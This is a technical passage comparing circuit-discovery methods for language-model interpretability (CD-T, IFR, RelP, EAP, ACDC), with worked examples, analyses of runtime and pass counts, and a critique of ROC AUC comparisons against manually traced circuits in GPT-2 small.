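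- **Fixing opposite signs.** β and γ can become large with opposite signs while their sum stays small, for example 50 and −49. After many layers this can make the calculation unstable. Where the signs differ, Hsu and colleagues set one part to zero and give the whole sum to the other.

β and γ always add up to the real activation, so Hsu and colleagues' claim that their equations involve "no approximations" is true of the total. But the split between them depends on how the rules treat the bias, the mixed terms and opposite signs, and different rules could give a different β with the same total.

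### CD-T's search and its pruning loop

The full procedure uses these scores to build a circuit from the output backwards:

1. Set the model's output as the target.
2. For each attention head before the target, split its output into the deviation from the mean and the mean, carry both parts forward to the target, and calculate the relevance score.
3. Add the highest-scoring heads to the circuit. In the comparison with other methods, the cutoff ranged from the 90th to the 99th percentile.
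4. Prune the circuit. Take out one head at a time, run the smaller circuit, and leave the head out if the task score is higher without it. Repeat until no removal helps.
5. Stop if the circuit's score is close to the full model's, or no better than it was in the previous round. Otherwise make the selected heads the new targets and return to step 2.

CD-T uses decomposition for the ranking in steps 2 and 3, but steps 4 and 5 are interventions because both score an ablated model. Each attempt to remove a head requires a new run, so one sweep of the loop over the 26-head circuit takes 26 runs, and the loop may need several sweeps. The loop resembles ACDC, except that it tests only the heads that CD-T has already selected.

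The paper describes the pruning in more than one way. The algorithm deletes a head only if the task score rises without it. That rule would delete negative name movers, as ACDC would with the logit difference as its metric, and would keep a head whose removal changed nothing. In the main text, Hsu and colleagues say that they often removed the heads with the smallest impact and sometimes did not prune at all. This version would keep the negative heads. Anyone reproducing a CD-T circuit needs to know which version was used.

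The first version had no pruning loop. It took the top six heads in each round, repeated the search on 20 medical reports, and kept the heads that appeared most often at each level. The later version also averages over examples, typically 10 to 100, and this averaging makes the ranking stable.

CD-T can in principle score any component, but Hsu and colleagues build circuits only from attention heads, either whole or at particular token positions. The MLPs all stay in the model, and the relevant part still passes through them on its way to the target. CD-T also doesn't separate a head's direct effect on another head from its effect through heads in between.

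### IFR: which vectors make up the state?

Every state of the residual stream is a sum of vectors, and IFR divides it into those vectors. *Information Flow Routes* (Ferrando and Voita, 2024) represents the model as a graph whose nodes are these states, one for each token position before and after each attention block and MLP. The edges are the operations that carry information between states. An attention head is therefore a set of edges in this graph, whereas CD-T treats it as a node.

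Suppose a state *y* is the sum of several vectors. IFR measures how much of *y* each vector *z* provides by how close *z* lies to *y*:

proximity(*z*, *y*) = max(‖*y*‖₁ − ‖*z* − *y*‖₁, 0)

The importance of *z* is its proximity divided by the total proximity of all the vectors in the sum, so the importances add up to one.

For example, the vector *y* = (3, 1) is the sum of (3, 0) and (0, 1). The size of *y* is 3 + 1 = 4. The vector (3, 0) differs from *y* by 1, so its proximity is 4 − 1 = 3. The vector (0, 1) differs from *y* by 3, so its proximity is 4 − 3 = 1. Their importances are 3/4 = 0.75 and 1/4 = 0.25.

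The formula works less well when vectors cancel. If the same *y* were the sum of (4, 1) and (−1, 0), the second vector would lie 5 away from *y*, which is more than *y*'s size of 4, so its proximity would be zero even though it lowers the first entry by a quarter. If *y* were the sum of (10, 0) and (−7, 1), both vectors would lie more than 4 away and both would get zero. So a head that writes strongly against what is already in the stream, as a negative name mover does, is likely to get a low score from IFR, while CD-T's unsigned ratio would give it a high one.

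### IFR through attention and MLPs

For an MLP, the sum has only two terms, the state before the MLP and the MLP's output. Attention is harder to decompose because a head's output mixes information from many positions. Ferrando and Voita treat the attention weights as constants for a given prompt, so the head's output is a plain sum with one vector per position. They call each of these a sub-edge. They also hold constant the scale in layer normalisation, which rescales the stream before it enters each component.

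The prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" has 14 tokens. At the last token, each of the 12 heads in a layer adds a vector from each of the 14 positions, so there are 168 sub-edges. The state after the attention block is the sum of these 168 vectors and the state before the block. IFR measures the importance of each of the 169 vectors, then adds up the importances of sub-edges that connect the same two positions.

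The search begins at the final state of the last token and works back:

1. Calculate the importance of each edge that enters the current state.
2. Keep the edges whose importance exceeds a threshold τ, along with the states they come from.
3. Repeat for each of those states until the search reaches the input.

For GPT-2 small, Ferrando and Voita used thresholds of 0.03 and 0.04. They first removed the sub-edges below the threshold, then rescaled the remaining ones and combined heads, but they saw no significant difference when they used the simpler order. MLPs generally score higher than heads because the method treats each MLP as a single vector but splits the attention block into many. A separate threshold for MLPs might correct for this, but Ferrando and Voita did not try one.

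The threshold applies to each step separately. If one edge provides 5% of the final state, and the state it comes from gets half its content from a second edge, a threshold of 0.04 keeps both edges, even though the path through them provides only about 2.5% of the final state. ACDC instead measures each edge's effect on the model's output, however far the edge is from the output.

### What IFR does without a corrupted prompt

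IFR needs only the prompt and one forward pass, with no corrupted prompt, reference set or task metric. Ferrando and Voita can therefore apply it to ordinary text, including sentences for which nobody has designed a contrast. They also avoid patching because people have to write the templates, the choice of template affects the result, and large models need too many interventions. They add that later heads can make up for an ablated one, which hides its normal role. IFR avoids this last problem because it does not disturb the model. For the same reason, it has little chance of finding IOI's backup name movers, which do almost nothing until the main name movers are ablated.

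Without a contrast, IFR is less specific than patching. It finds what contributes to the state, including components the model uses on nearly every sentence, such as the heads that copy information from the previous token. It does not isolate what makes the model choose "Mary" over "John". To do that, Ferrando and Voita also run IFR on sentences with three different names. They count a head as active on a prompt if at least one of its sub-edges survives the threshold, then compare how often each head is active on these sentences and on the IOI sentences. This again requires choosing a contrast, although the two sets do not have to match token by token.

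Because IFR holds the attention weights constant, its routes also don't explain why a head attends to a particular position. When a name mover copies "Mary" to the last token, IFR follows the route back to the position of "Mary". The S-inhibition heads, which are responsible for the name mover attending there, enter the routes only if their own output makes up enough of the residual stream at the last token.

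### RelP: a different backward pass

RelP starts from the same place as EAP and attribution patching, which multiply the change in an activation between two prompts by a gradient. Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, replace the gradient with a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a 2015 method for explaining a network's output by passing it back through the layers. The score of component *n* is

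score(*n*) = (corrupted activation of *n* − clean activation of *n*) · ρ(*n*)

averaged over the prompt pairs. A negative score means that patching the component should lower the metric. The coefficient ρ comes from a backward pass on the clean prompt.

LRP starts with the value of the metric, called relevance, and divides it among the inputs of each layer in proportion to what they contributed. The total stays the same from layer to layer, which is called conservation. Suppose a unit has inputs 2 and 4 with weights 3 and 1, so its output is 6 + 4 = 10, and it has a relevance of 5. The inputs then receive relevances of 3 and 2. Dividing each input's relevance by its activation gives the coefficients, 1.5 and 0.5. If the corrupted prompt changes the first input from 2 to 1, the RelP score for that input is (1 − 2) × 1.5 = −1.5.

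For linear layers, Jafari and colleagues use the basic LRP rule, which gives the same result as an ordinary gradient. (Two variants, the ε-rule and the γ-rule, reduce noise or favour positive contributions.) The differences between RelP and attribution patching come from the nonlinear parts of the model:

| Part of the model | RelP rule | Where Jafari and colleagues used it |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | Hold the scale constant | All models |
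| Activation function (GELU, SiLU) | Treat the function as a gate and hold the gate constant | All models |
| Attention | Hold the attention weights constant | None |
| Multiplicative gate | Halve the gradient | Qwen2 and Gemma 2 models |

In code, the rules are small changes to the model's backward pass. The forward pass stays the same, so the model's activations and predictions do too. RelP therefore needs the same three passes as attribution patching.

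### A GELU unit under RelP

GELU, the activation function in GPT-2, multiplies its input *x* by Φ(*x*), the probability that a standard normal random variable is less than *x*. Φ(*x*) acts as a gate, since it is close to 0 for very negative inputs and close to 1 for large positive ones. The gradient of GELU includes the effect of changes in both *x* and the gate. RelP treats the gate as a constant, so its coefficient is Φ(*x*).

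Suppose the clean input to a GELU unit is −1 and the corrupted input is 2. The gate at −1 is 0.159, so the clean output is −0.159. The gate at 2 is 0.977, so the corrupted output is 1.954.

| | Calculation | Change in output |
|---|---|---|
| True change | 1.954 − (−0.159) | +2.11 |
| Gradient estimate | −0.083 × 3 | −0.25 |
| RelP estimate | 0.159 × 3 | +0.48 |

The gradient estimate has the wrong sign because GELU's slope is negative for inputs below about −0.75. The gate is never negative, so RelP gets the sign right for this unit. It still captures less than a quarter of the change because it holds the gate at its value on the clean prompt, where the gate was mostly closed. The error is the corrupted input times the change in the gate, or 2 × (0.977 − 0.159) = 1.64.

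In the opposite direction, from 2 to −1, the true change is −2.11, the gradient estimate is −3.26 and the RelP estimate is −2.93. RelP is again closer, but by a smaller margin. EAP-IG would also reduce this kind of error, but it needs several backward passes.

### Normalisation, gates and attention under RelP

Layer normalisation is one reason attribution patching does badly on the whole residual stream. Suppose the stream has only two numbers and the model divides it by its length. A clean stream of (3, 4) has length 5 and becomes (0.6, 0.8). If patching changes the stream to (−3, −4), the normalised stream becomes (−0.6, −0.8), a change of (−1.2, −1.6). Attribution patching estimates this change as zero, because the patch moves the stream along its own direction, where the gradient of the normalisation is zero. RelP divides the change in the stream, (−6, −8), by the clean length of 5, which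 gives the exact answer.

If patching instead changed the stream to (6, 8), the normalised stream would not change. The gradient estimate of zero would be right, and RelP would wrongly predict a change of (0.6, 0.8). RelP's rule is exact when the clean and corrupted streams have the same norm. This is a reasonable assumption for two sentences that differ only in a name, and it probably explains part of RelP's advantage on the residual stream.

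Newer models often have gated MLPs, which multiply two numbers that both depend on the input. If the numbers are 2 and 3, the output is 6. Multiplying each number by its gradient gives 2 × 3 = 6 and 3 × 2 = 6, which add up to 12, twice the output. RelP halves the gradients, so the contributions add up to 6. But the halved gradients are less accurate for some changes. If patching moves the numbers to 4 and 5, the product rises by 14. The full gradients predict a rise of 10, and the halved ones predict 5.

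The attention rule would hold the attention weights constant, as IFR does, so no relevance would reach the queries and keys. The S-inhibition heads would then get no credit for changing where the name movers attend. Jafari and colleagues list the rule but did not use it in their experiments, so their backward pass treats attention weights as attribution patching does. They found that RelP improved less on attention outputs than on the other parts of the model, and suggest that a better attention rule might help.

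### Why RelP belongs to both families

RelP is a patching method in that it estimates the effect of replacing one activation with another. It therefore needs a corrupted prompt and a metric, and its results depend on how the two prompts differ. Its coefficients, however, come from rules that conserve relevance, which is a requirement on contributions to a single run. For each layer type in the table, the rule gives the exact effect of patching if the patch sets the layer's whole input to zero, because removing the input then takes away exactly its contribution. With GELU, for example, moving the input from *x* to 0 gives an estimate of −*x*Φ(*x*), which is exactly the change in the output. For any other corrupted activation, RelP is an approximation, and conservation does not guarantee that it will be a good one.

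Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, developed the same approach at about the same time. They describe the backward pass as an ordinary gradient through a replacement model whose nonlinear parts have been made linear. They also made a version without the corrupted prompt, in which the score is the clean activation times the coefficient, as if the corrupted activation were zero. This version is purely a decomposition method, although they still ablate the original model to check the circuits it finds. They used it to score individual MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, a much larger model than GPT-2 small.

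Arora and colleagues also score the edges between neurons. They multiply the sending neuron's activation by the gradient of the receiving neuron in the replacement model, which shows how much of the receiver's activation comes from the sender. They then multiply the sender's share of that activation by the receiver's importance for the output. If a sender provides 3 of a receiver's activation of 4, and the receiver's own score is 0.8, the edge gets 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6. Blocking the gradient through the MLPs in between leaves only the direct effect of one neuron on another, while letting it through gives the total effect, a distinction CD-T cannot make.

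Unlike Jafari and colleagues, Arora and colleagues hold the attention weights constant, so their scores show what the heads move between tokens but not why the heads attend to those tokens. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) uses the same attention rule with Pythia, another family of language models, and scores each neuron's contribution to the clean run. RelP only proposes candidate neurons, which the researchers then test with interventions. In a one-billion-parameter model, both RelP and integrated gradients ranked all 18 neurons in the final circuit among their top 35. This is encouraging, but RelP's agreement with the final circuit is partly a result of its role in choosing the candidates.

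Two papers that both use RelP may therefore be scoring different things. A reader has to check whether the score uses a corrupted prompt and whether the backward pass holds the attention weights constant. The same table can serve for CD-T and IFR:

| Method | Inputs needed | Unit scored | Sign of the score | What the method holds constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CD-T | Task prompts, a reference set for the means, a task metric | Attention head, either whole or at one token position | Unsigned when the targets are heads; can be signed when the target is the output | Nothing in the later version; attention weights in the first |
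| IFR | One prompt | Edge between two states of the residual stream, which can be split by head | Unsigned; vectors that oppose the state get zero | Attention weights and the normalisation scale |
| RelP (Jafari and colleagues) | Pairs of clean and corrupted prompts, a task metric | Any component's output, or the residual stream | Signed | The normalisation scale and the activation function's gate |
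| RelP without a corrupted prompt (Arora and colleagues) | Clean prompts, a task metric | MLP neuron, or edge between two neurons | Signed | The normalisation scale, the activation function's gate and attention weights |

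## Measuring the speedup

Running the model takes most of the time needed to find a circuit, so the number of runs gives a first estimate of each method's speed. Measured times also depend on the GPU, the number of prompts and how much of the procedure the researchers timed. These conditions vary so much that published times for ACDC on the IOI task range from eight minutes to hours.

### Model passes for GPT-2 small

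In the table below, a pass is one run over the whole set of prompts, either forward to compute the output or backward to compute gradients.

| Method | What it runs | Passes |
|---|---|---|
| ACDC | One forward pass per edge tested | Up to 32,923 |
| EAP, RelP | Two forward passes and one backward | 3 |
| EAP-IG with five steps | Six forward passes and five backward | 11 |
| Integrated gradients with 20 to 300 steps | One forward and one backward pass per step, plus one forward pass on the corrupted prompts | 41 to 601 |
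| IFR | One forward pass, then vector arithmetic | 1 |
| CD-T | One forward-like propagation per source head in each round, plus pruning runs | 144 in the first round alone |

The figure of 32,923 tests for ACDC is a maximum. Once ACDC has cut every edge out of a head, a program can skip the edges into that head, of which there are 432 for a head in the last layer. If only nine heads and no MLPs remain, the search needs at most 157 tests at the output and 432 for each head, or about 4,000 in total. A very low threshold keeps most heads connected and brings the total closer to 32,923. The threshold can therefore change ACDC's runtime severalfold on the same model and prompts.

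Syed and colleagues argued that EAP is fast because it needs the same three passes however many edges the graph has, and they judged its circuits competitive with ACDC's. They found that patching every edge of GPT-2 small exactly would take too much compute, so they did this only for the four-layer docstring model. EAP also saves time when a user wants circuits of several sizes, because one set of scores ranks all the edges and the user can keep any number of them, while ACDC needs a new search for each threshold. Running ACDC only on the edges that EAP keeps takes far less compute than running it on the whole graph. If EAP keeps 1,000 edges, ACDC runs 1,000 tests, about a thirtieth of the full number.

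The vector arithmetic in IFR adds little computation to the forward pass. In the 14-token prompt about Mary and John, the 144 heads produce 15,120 vectors, one for each head and each pairing of a position with itself or an earlier one. Building these vectors and comparing them with the sums they belong to takes less than a tenth as much arithmetic as the forward pass.

The differences grow with model size. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers of 32 heads, so by the same count ACDC has about 1.6 million edges to test and CD-T has 1,024 source heads in its first round. EAP still needs three passes and IFR one, although each pass takes longer.

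### Why CD-T needs more than one pass

Each CD-T propagation covers only one source head, so the search has to run one for every source head. In their complexity analysis, Hsu and colleagues estimate that each decomposition takes about as much computation as one forward pass, and they describe the core of the algorithm as a loop over every node that might matter to the current targets.

In their account of IOI, they trace back from the output to the name movers, then to the S-inhibition heads, then to the induction heads. With whole heads as sources, the output has 144 heads before it, the name movers have 120 (the latest is in layer 10), the S-inhibition heads have 96, and the induction heads they found, all in layer 5, have 60. The four rounds therefore take 420 propagations.

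Caching reduces the computation. Nothing before the source head changes, so the program can reuse those activations from an ordinary run. It can also stop when it reaches the last target. For a source in layer 9 with the output as its target, it runs only the last part of the network. Over the four rounds, the 420 propagations cover about as many layers as 180 full passes. But the equations multiply both β and γ by each weight matrix, so the work per layer is probably closer to twice that of an ordinary pass. Hsu and colleagues estimate that a decomposition needs less than three times the memory of a forward pass.

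Batching makes the propagations finish sooner without reducing the arithmetic. The score for head 7.9 does not depend on the score for head 3.0, so a GPU with enough memory can work on many sources at once. ACDC can batch the prompts, but it has to test the edges in order because each result decides which circuit the next test starts from. This probably accounts for part of the gap in measured time between the two methods.

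The pruning loop adds more runs. If each of four rounds added 14 heads, about a tenth of the total, and the loop removed none, testing every head added so far once per round would take 14 + 28 + 42 + 56 = 140 runs.

CD-T on whole heads needs about as much computation as a few hundred passes, far less than ACDC's maximum and far more than EAP's three passes. The computation is proportional to the number of prompts and the number of sources. Splitting each head by position in a 14-token prompt raises the first round from 144 sources to 2,016. ACDC would have up to 461,000 edges to test on the same prompt, and Hsu and colleagues call the time this would take impractical.

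### CD-T against path patching and ACDC

The first version of the CD-T paper reports a much smaller speedup than the later one. Hsu and colleagues fine-tuned BERT to read a cancer grade from pathology reports that averaged 471 tokens, then timed one round of the search, which builds one level of a circuit. Path patching took 3 hours 37 minutes, 1.9 times as long as CD-T, which took 1 hour 52 minutes. CD-T needs one run per source head, while path patching needs two. The first finds how replacing the head's output with its mean changes the targets, and the second finds how the changed targets alter the model's output.

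CD-T's speed advantage may have been smaller for a whole circuit than for a single level. Both searches selected six heads per level. The CD-T circuit had 30 heads and the path patching circuit had 18, so CD-T needed five levels and path patching needed three. At the average time per level, the complete circuit would have taken about 9.4 hours with CD-T and 10.9 hours with path patching.

The first experiment had far more sources, which can explain why one round of CD-T took nearly two hours there but "seconds" in the later version. Hsu and colleagues say the 30 heads are 0.04% of all the heads in the model. BERT has only 144 heads, so the percentage makes sense only if they counted each head separately at each of 512 token positions, which gives 73,728 sources. That is roughly a tenth of a second per source, and at that rate 144 whole heads would take about 13 seconds.

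In the later version, Hsu and colleagues compared CD-T with ACDC and EAP on IOI, greater-than and docstring, using an NVIDIA A100 GPU. They averaged each method's runtime over a range of thresholds. They report that the search took hours with ACDC and seconds with CD-T, and that EAP took about as long as CD-T. They did not split heads by position in these timings, because EAP does not support this and ACDC would have taken too long. They used 25 prompts to find the IOI circuit and 100 for each of the other two tasks.

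The similar times for EAP and CD-T are surprising because EAP needs three passes and CD-T a few hundred. A pass through GPT-2 small on 25 short prompts takes very little time on an A100, so loading the model and preparing the data may have made up much of both runtimes. If so, the times would not be similar on a larger model. Because the measured times are similar, Hsu and colleagues demonstrate a speed advantage for CD-T only over ACDC and path patching.

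### Five seconds against eight minutes

Ferrando and Voita describe IFR as about 100 times faster than patching. On the IOI task, they compare 5 seconds for IFR with 8 minutes for ACDC on a batch of 50 prompts, a ratio of 96. They took the ACDC time from Conmy and colleagues' paper and did not time the two methods side by side. They also don't name the GPU that ran IFR in the comparison.

IFR also needs a second run, on sentences with three different names, to identify the heads specific to IOI. If that took another 5 seconds, the ratio would fall to about 48.

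*arena hackathon attribution patching* compares the same 8 minutes for ACDC with the time taken by a hackathon prototype of attribution patching that later grew into EAP. It reports that the prototype found the important IOI heads in under 4.1 seconds, about 117 times faster than ACDC, even though it ran on an A10, a less powerful GPU than the A100 listed for ACDC. Part of the difference comes from the output, since the prototype picked out heads and ACDC tests edges.

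### Six methods in one library

Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *CircuitKIT*, provide an independent comparison, with all the methods in one software library. They ran each method on IOI in GPT-2 small with 256 prompts to find the circuit and another 256 to evaluate it:

| Method | Time (seconds) | ACDC's time as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| CD-T | 25 | 133 |
| IBCircuit | 63 | 53 |
| EAP | 66 | 50 |
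| EAP-IG | 87 | 38 |
| EAP-GP | 140 | 24 |
| ACDC | 3,322 | 1 |

(IBCircuit trains a set of adjustable switches on the model's components to find the ones it can do without. EAP-GP is a variant of EAP-IG that follows a curved path between the two prompts.)

These times include the search for the circuit and its evaluation. If the evaluation took equally long for every method, the ratios for the search alone would be larger. EAP-IG runs the model several times as often as EAP but took only about a third longer, so those runs can't account for most of the time. The times also rise slowly with model size. On Llama-3.2-1B, which is about ten times the size of GPT-2 small, the search took 82 seconds with EAP and 140 with EAP-IG. Across six model families, EAP-IG took from 86 seconds on GPT-2 small to 366 seconds on Phi-2, which has more than 20 times as many parameters.

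CD-T was 2.6 times faster than EAP, although EAP should be faster judging by pass counts. Seth and colleagues' version of CD-T differs from the search that Hsu and colleagues timed because it ranks MLPs along with attention heads, and MLPs took twelve of its top fifteen places. Their description covers only how much each component contributes to the prediction, which suggests a single round with no search back from one set of heads to another. The 25-second time is therefore good evidence that CD-T's propagation is fast on a small model, but weaker evidence about the speed of the full procedure, which includes several rounds and pruning.

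### Why ACDC takes minutes in one paper and hours in another

| Who reports the time | IOI prompts | GPU | What the time covers | ACDC's time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ferrando and Voita, quoting Conmy and colleagues | 50 | A100, according to the hackathon developers | One search | 8 minutes |
| Seth and colleagues | 256 | Not listed in the protocol | One search and the evaluation | 55 minutes |
| Hsu and colleagues | 25 for CD-T, presumably the same for ACDC | A100 | Average over a range of thresholds | "often takes hours" |

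The number of prompts explains most of the gap between 8 and 55 minutes. Seth and colleagues used 256 prompts instead of 50, and 8 minutes multiplied by 256/50 is 41 minutes. The evaluation, a different GPU or a different program could account for the rest.

The "hours" are harder to explain, since Hsu and colleagues used the same type of GPU and probably fewer prompts. They may have divided the model into more edges. If the 8 minutes is for the run in which Conmy and colleagues merged each head's query, key and value inputs, keeping those inputs separate would nearly triple the number of edges and raise the time to about 23 minutes. Low thresholds would also slow the search, because fewer heads drop out early. But it is hard to see how these differences would make a single run on 25 prompts take hours.

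Hsu and colleagues describe the baselines as "node-level," probably meaning that ACDC tested edges without splitting them by position. If ACDC had removed whole nodes one at a time, it would have needed about 157 tests, fewer than CD-T's propagations, and would have finished quickly.

The runtime that Hsu and colleagues report would fit better as the total for a whole range of thresholds, since twenty searches of 8 minutes each take 2 hours and 40 minutes. However, they write that they averaged the runtime across runs. Without the individual times, the cause remains uncertain.

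In the better-documented timings, the fast methods run roughly 25 to 130 times as fast as one ACDC search on GPT-2 small. Only Hsu and colleagues claim a larger speedup, from hours to seconds. This may be what a user experiences when trying many thresholds, but CD-T also has to repeat much of its search when the threshold changes, because the heads it selects in one round become the targets of the next.

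### A checklist for a fair timing

- **Use the same unit.** Both methods should score whole heads, heads at each position, or edges. Whether heads' query, key and value inputs are separate also matters, since merging them cuts ACDC's graph to about a third.
- **Use the same prompts and the same number of them.** The report should give the length of the prompts too, because splitting by position makes long texts much more expensive.
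- **Run both methods on the same GPU,** with the largest batch that each can handle. A time taken from another paper is only a rough guide.
- **Include the whole search.** For ACDC and EAP, this means the run on the corrupted prompts. For CD-T, it means calculating the reference means, every round of propagation and every pruning run.
- **Include the tuning.** If the user tries ten thresholds, the cost is the time for all ten. For EAP this is one set of scores plus ten quick selections, while ACDC has to start again each time. Hsu and colleagues also had to tune how many heads CD-T keeps in each round.
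- **Time the evaluation separately,** along with loading the model. On a small model these can take longer than the search.
- **Report the work people did beforehand.** Seth and colleagues call the construction of matched prompt pairs the practical bottleneck for methods such as EAP. In a test with 334 rows of data, their software had to discard 69 because the clean and corrupted prompts had different lengths. IFR and CD-T avoid this cost because they need no matched pairs.

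## Comparing recovered heads with manual circuits

A faster method is only useful if it finds the right components, which researchers usually check by comparing its output with circuits traced by hand. Hsu and colleagues report that CD-T has an average ROC AUC of 97% across the IOI, greater-than and docstring tasks, higher than EAP and ACDC. ROC AUC summarizes a whole ranking in one number, so it doesn't show which heads a method found or missed.

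### From a threshold sweep to one number

Conmy and colleagues treat circuit discovery as classifying each edge or node of the model as inside or outside the manual circuit. The true-positive rate is the share of the manual circuit that a discovery method keeps, and the false-positive rate is the share of everything else that it keeps. Loosening the method's threshold raises both rates. The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate across thresholds, and the AUC is the area under the curve.

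Suppose, as an invented example, that a model has eight heads, that three of them are in the manual circuit, and that the method ranks those three first, second and fourth:

| Heads kept | True-positive rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 0 |
| 3 | 2/3 | 1/5 |
| 4 | 1 | 1/5 |
| 8 | 1 | 1 |

The area is 2/3 × 1/5 + 1 × 4/5 = 14/15, or about 0.93. Counting pairs gives the same answer. There are 3 × 5 = 15 ways to pick one head from the circuit and one from outside it, and the circuit's head ranks higher in 14 of them. The AUC is therefore the probability that a randomly chosen head from the manual circuit ranks above a randomly chosen head outside it. A random ranking gets 0.5 on average.

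Because the AUC depends only on order, it can compare methods whose thresholds have different units, such as ACDC's τ and EAP's *k*. It doesn't show whether a user would have picked a good threshold. It can also make a method look better than it is when the circuit is a small part of the model. In Conmy and colleagues' version, the manual IOI circuit has 1,041 of the model's 32,923 edges. A method that kept all of these and 3% of the other edges would have a very high AUC, but nearly half the edges it kept would be outside the manual circuit.

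### ACDC's score depends on its settings

Each ACDC run returns a single circuit and doesn't rank edges, so Conmy and colleagues ran it at many thresholds and plotted each run's true-positive rate against its false-positive rate. They drew a curve through the runs that no other run beat on both rates. Between points they held the true-positive rate flat, which is a pessimistic estimate.

When there are few points, the rule for joining them can change the AUC substantially. In the IOI run that kept nine heads, all nine were among the 26 in the manual circuit, so the true-positive rate for heads was 9/26, or 35%, and the false-positive rate was zero. If this were the only run, joining the points with steps would give an AUC of 0.35, while a straight line from this point to the corner where the method keeps everything would give 0.67.

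Conmy and colleagues also varied the metric and the values that replace the deleted edges. These are ACDC's AUCs:

| Unit scored | Metric | Replacement values | Docstring | Greater-than | IOI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edges | KL divergence | corrupted prompt | 0.982 | 0.853 | 0.869 |
| Nodes | KL divergence | corrupted prompt | 0.950 | 0.890 | 0.880 |
| Edges | task metric | corrupted prompt | 0.972 | 0.461 | 0.589 |
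| Nodes | task metric | corrupted prompt | 0.938 | 0.766 | 0.777 |
| Edges | KL divergence | zeros | 0.906 | 0.701 | 0.539 |
| Nodes | KL divergence | zeros | 0.837 | 0.887 | 0.458 |

With KL divergence and corrupted activations, ACDC beat the other two methods on all three tasks. It did slightly worse than chance on greater-than edges with the task metric, and worse than chance on IOI nodes with zeros in place of corrupted activations. An AUC for ACDC is therefore hard to interpret without the settings used. Hsu and colleagues used the KL version, which is the fair choice. Its average node AUC is 0.91 in Conmy and colleagues' results.

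Conmy and colleagues also doubt that the manual circuits are a reliable standard. The researchers who traced them often reported gaps in their own understanding, and they probably included some unnecessary edges and missed some important ones. A method can therefore score worse for correctly leaving out an unnecessary edge or for finding an important one that the researchers missed.

### EAP matches the manual circuits better than ACDC does

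Syed and colleagues compared EAP with ACDC on the edges of the same three circuits, using the whole ranking for EAP and a sweep of thresholds for ACDC. EAP had the highest AUC on two tasks, and ACDC with KL divergence had the highest on the third. Syed and colleagues concluded that EAP is better on average.

They call this surprising, because EAP only approximates the patching that ACDC does exactly. Conmy and colleagues had already found a similar result with HISP, an older head-pruning score whose adapted formula is nearly the same as EAP's. With the task metric, HISP scored 0.836 on IOI edges against ACDC's 0.589, and 0.706 on greater-than edges against 0.461. On docstring, ACDC scored much higher than HISP.

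EAP agrees with the manual circuit better than ACDC does, probably in part because the two methods search differently. ACDC can delete one of two heads that do the same job, and when its metric is the logit difference, it deletes heads that work against the right answer. The manual IOI circuit includes both kinds of head, and EAP may keep them because it scores every edge in the intact model. Better agreement with the manual circuit doesn't mean that EAP estimates the effect of patching well.

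Syed and colleagues also grouped EAP's scores on IOI by the class of head each edge starts from. Edges from name movers have mostly negative scores, because patching them lowers the logit difference, and edges from negative name movers have mostly positive ones. The scores for edges from previous-token, duplicate-token, induction and S-inhibition heads centre on zero. Only six edges outside the manual circuit have scores beyond ±0.25. The edges EAP ranks highest are therefore likely to belong to the manual circuit, but they probably come mainly from the heads nearest the output.

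### What the 97% for CD-T measures

Hsu and colleagues scored methods on attention heads (144 in GPT-2 small and 32 in the docstring model). EAP did slightly worse than CD-T on IOI and greater-than, and ACDC did no better than the other methods on any task. Hsu and colleagues attribute CD-T's lead to its ability to find negative and supporting heads, such as IOI's negative and backup name movers.

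Those two classes make up ten of the 26 heads in the manual IOI circuit. A method that ranked the other 16 heads at the top and placed these ten at random would get an AUC of about 0.81. So CD-T's lead on IOI could come entirely from heads that oppose the right answer or do little on an ordinary prompt. Someone who only wants to know how the model gets the answer right has less reason to care about that lead.

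The gaps between methods may also depend on very few heads. The greater-than reference has eight heads, which gives 8 × 136 = 1,088 pairs of a reference head and a non-reference head. If a single reference head drops 30 places in the ranking, the AUC falls by nearly three points.

With CD-T's cutoff at the 90th percentile or higher, four rounds would keep at most 56 heads in GPT-2 small. If those included all 26 manual heads, the false-positive rate would reach only 25%, and the rest of the ROC curve would depend on how the last point was joined to the top-right corner. Hsu and colleagues don't say how they joined it, so their 97% may not be comparable with the 0.91 for ACDC in Conmy and colleagues' results.

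Comparing nodes instead of edges probably put ACDC at little disadvantage. Conmy and colleagues consider node scores less appropriate for ACDC, but its node and edge scores differ by less than four points in the KL runs with corrupted prompts. A larger limitation is that CD-T doesn't score edges, so the comparison can't show whether CD-T would find the right connections between the heads.

Hsu and colleagues also leave EAP-IG out of the comparison because, they say, it performs about as well as EAP on these tasks and takes longer. That is reasonable for a test of speed, but the 97% is therefore not compared directly with EAP-IG, the more accurate gradient method.

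### Two oddities in the reference lists

Hsu and colleagues list the heads they used as the manual circuit for each task. Their IOI list has 26 entries, and 25 of them match the circuit in Wang and colleagues. The other is head 11.0, where Wang and colleagues have 11.10, one of the two negative name movers. This is almost certainly a misprint, because Hsu and colleagues correctly name 11.10 elsewhere in the same appendix.

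If the misprint was also in the code, it would have lowered the scores of good methods. Suppose a method ranked the 26 true heads above all the others, with 11.10 first and 11.0 in the middle of the rest. It would be penalized for ranking 11.10 so high and 11.0 so low, and its AUC would be about 97% instead of 100%. The error would lower CD-T's score in particular, because CD-T ranks 11.10 highly.

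The greater-than list contains the seven heads in the main circuit that Hanna, Liu and Variengien describe, plus head 6.1. A method that ranked those seven first but put 6.1 in the middle of the remaining heads would lose about six points.

### CD-T on IOI, head by head

Hsu and colleagues also show which heads CD-T picks out in IOI. They start from the output and work back, reading the most relevant heads off a heatmap at each stage:

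| Class | Manual heads that CD-T found | Manual heads not named among its findings |
|---|---|---|
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | none |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | none |
| Backup name mover | 10.2, 10.6, 10.10 | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 11.2, 11.9 |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.10 | 8.6 |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9 | 6.9 |
| Duplicate-token | 3.0 | 0.1, 0.10 |
| Previous-token | 4.11 | 2.2 (a "top contender") |

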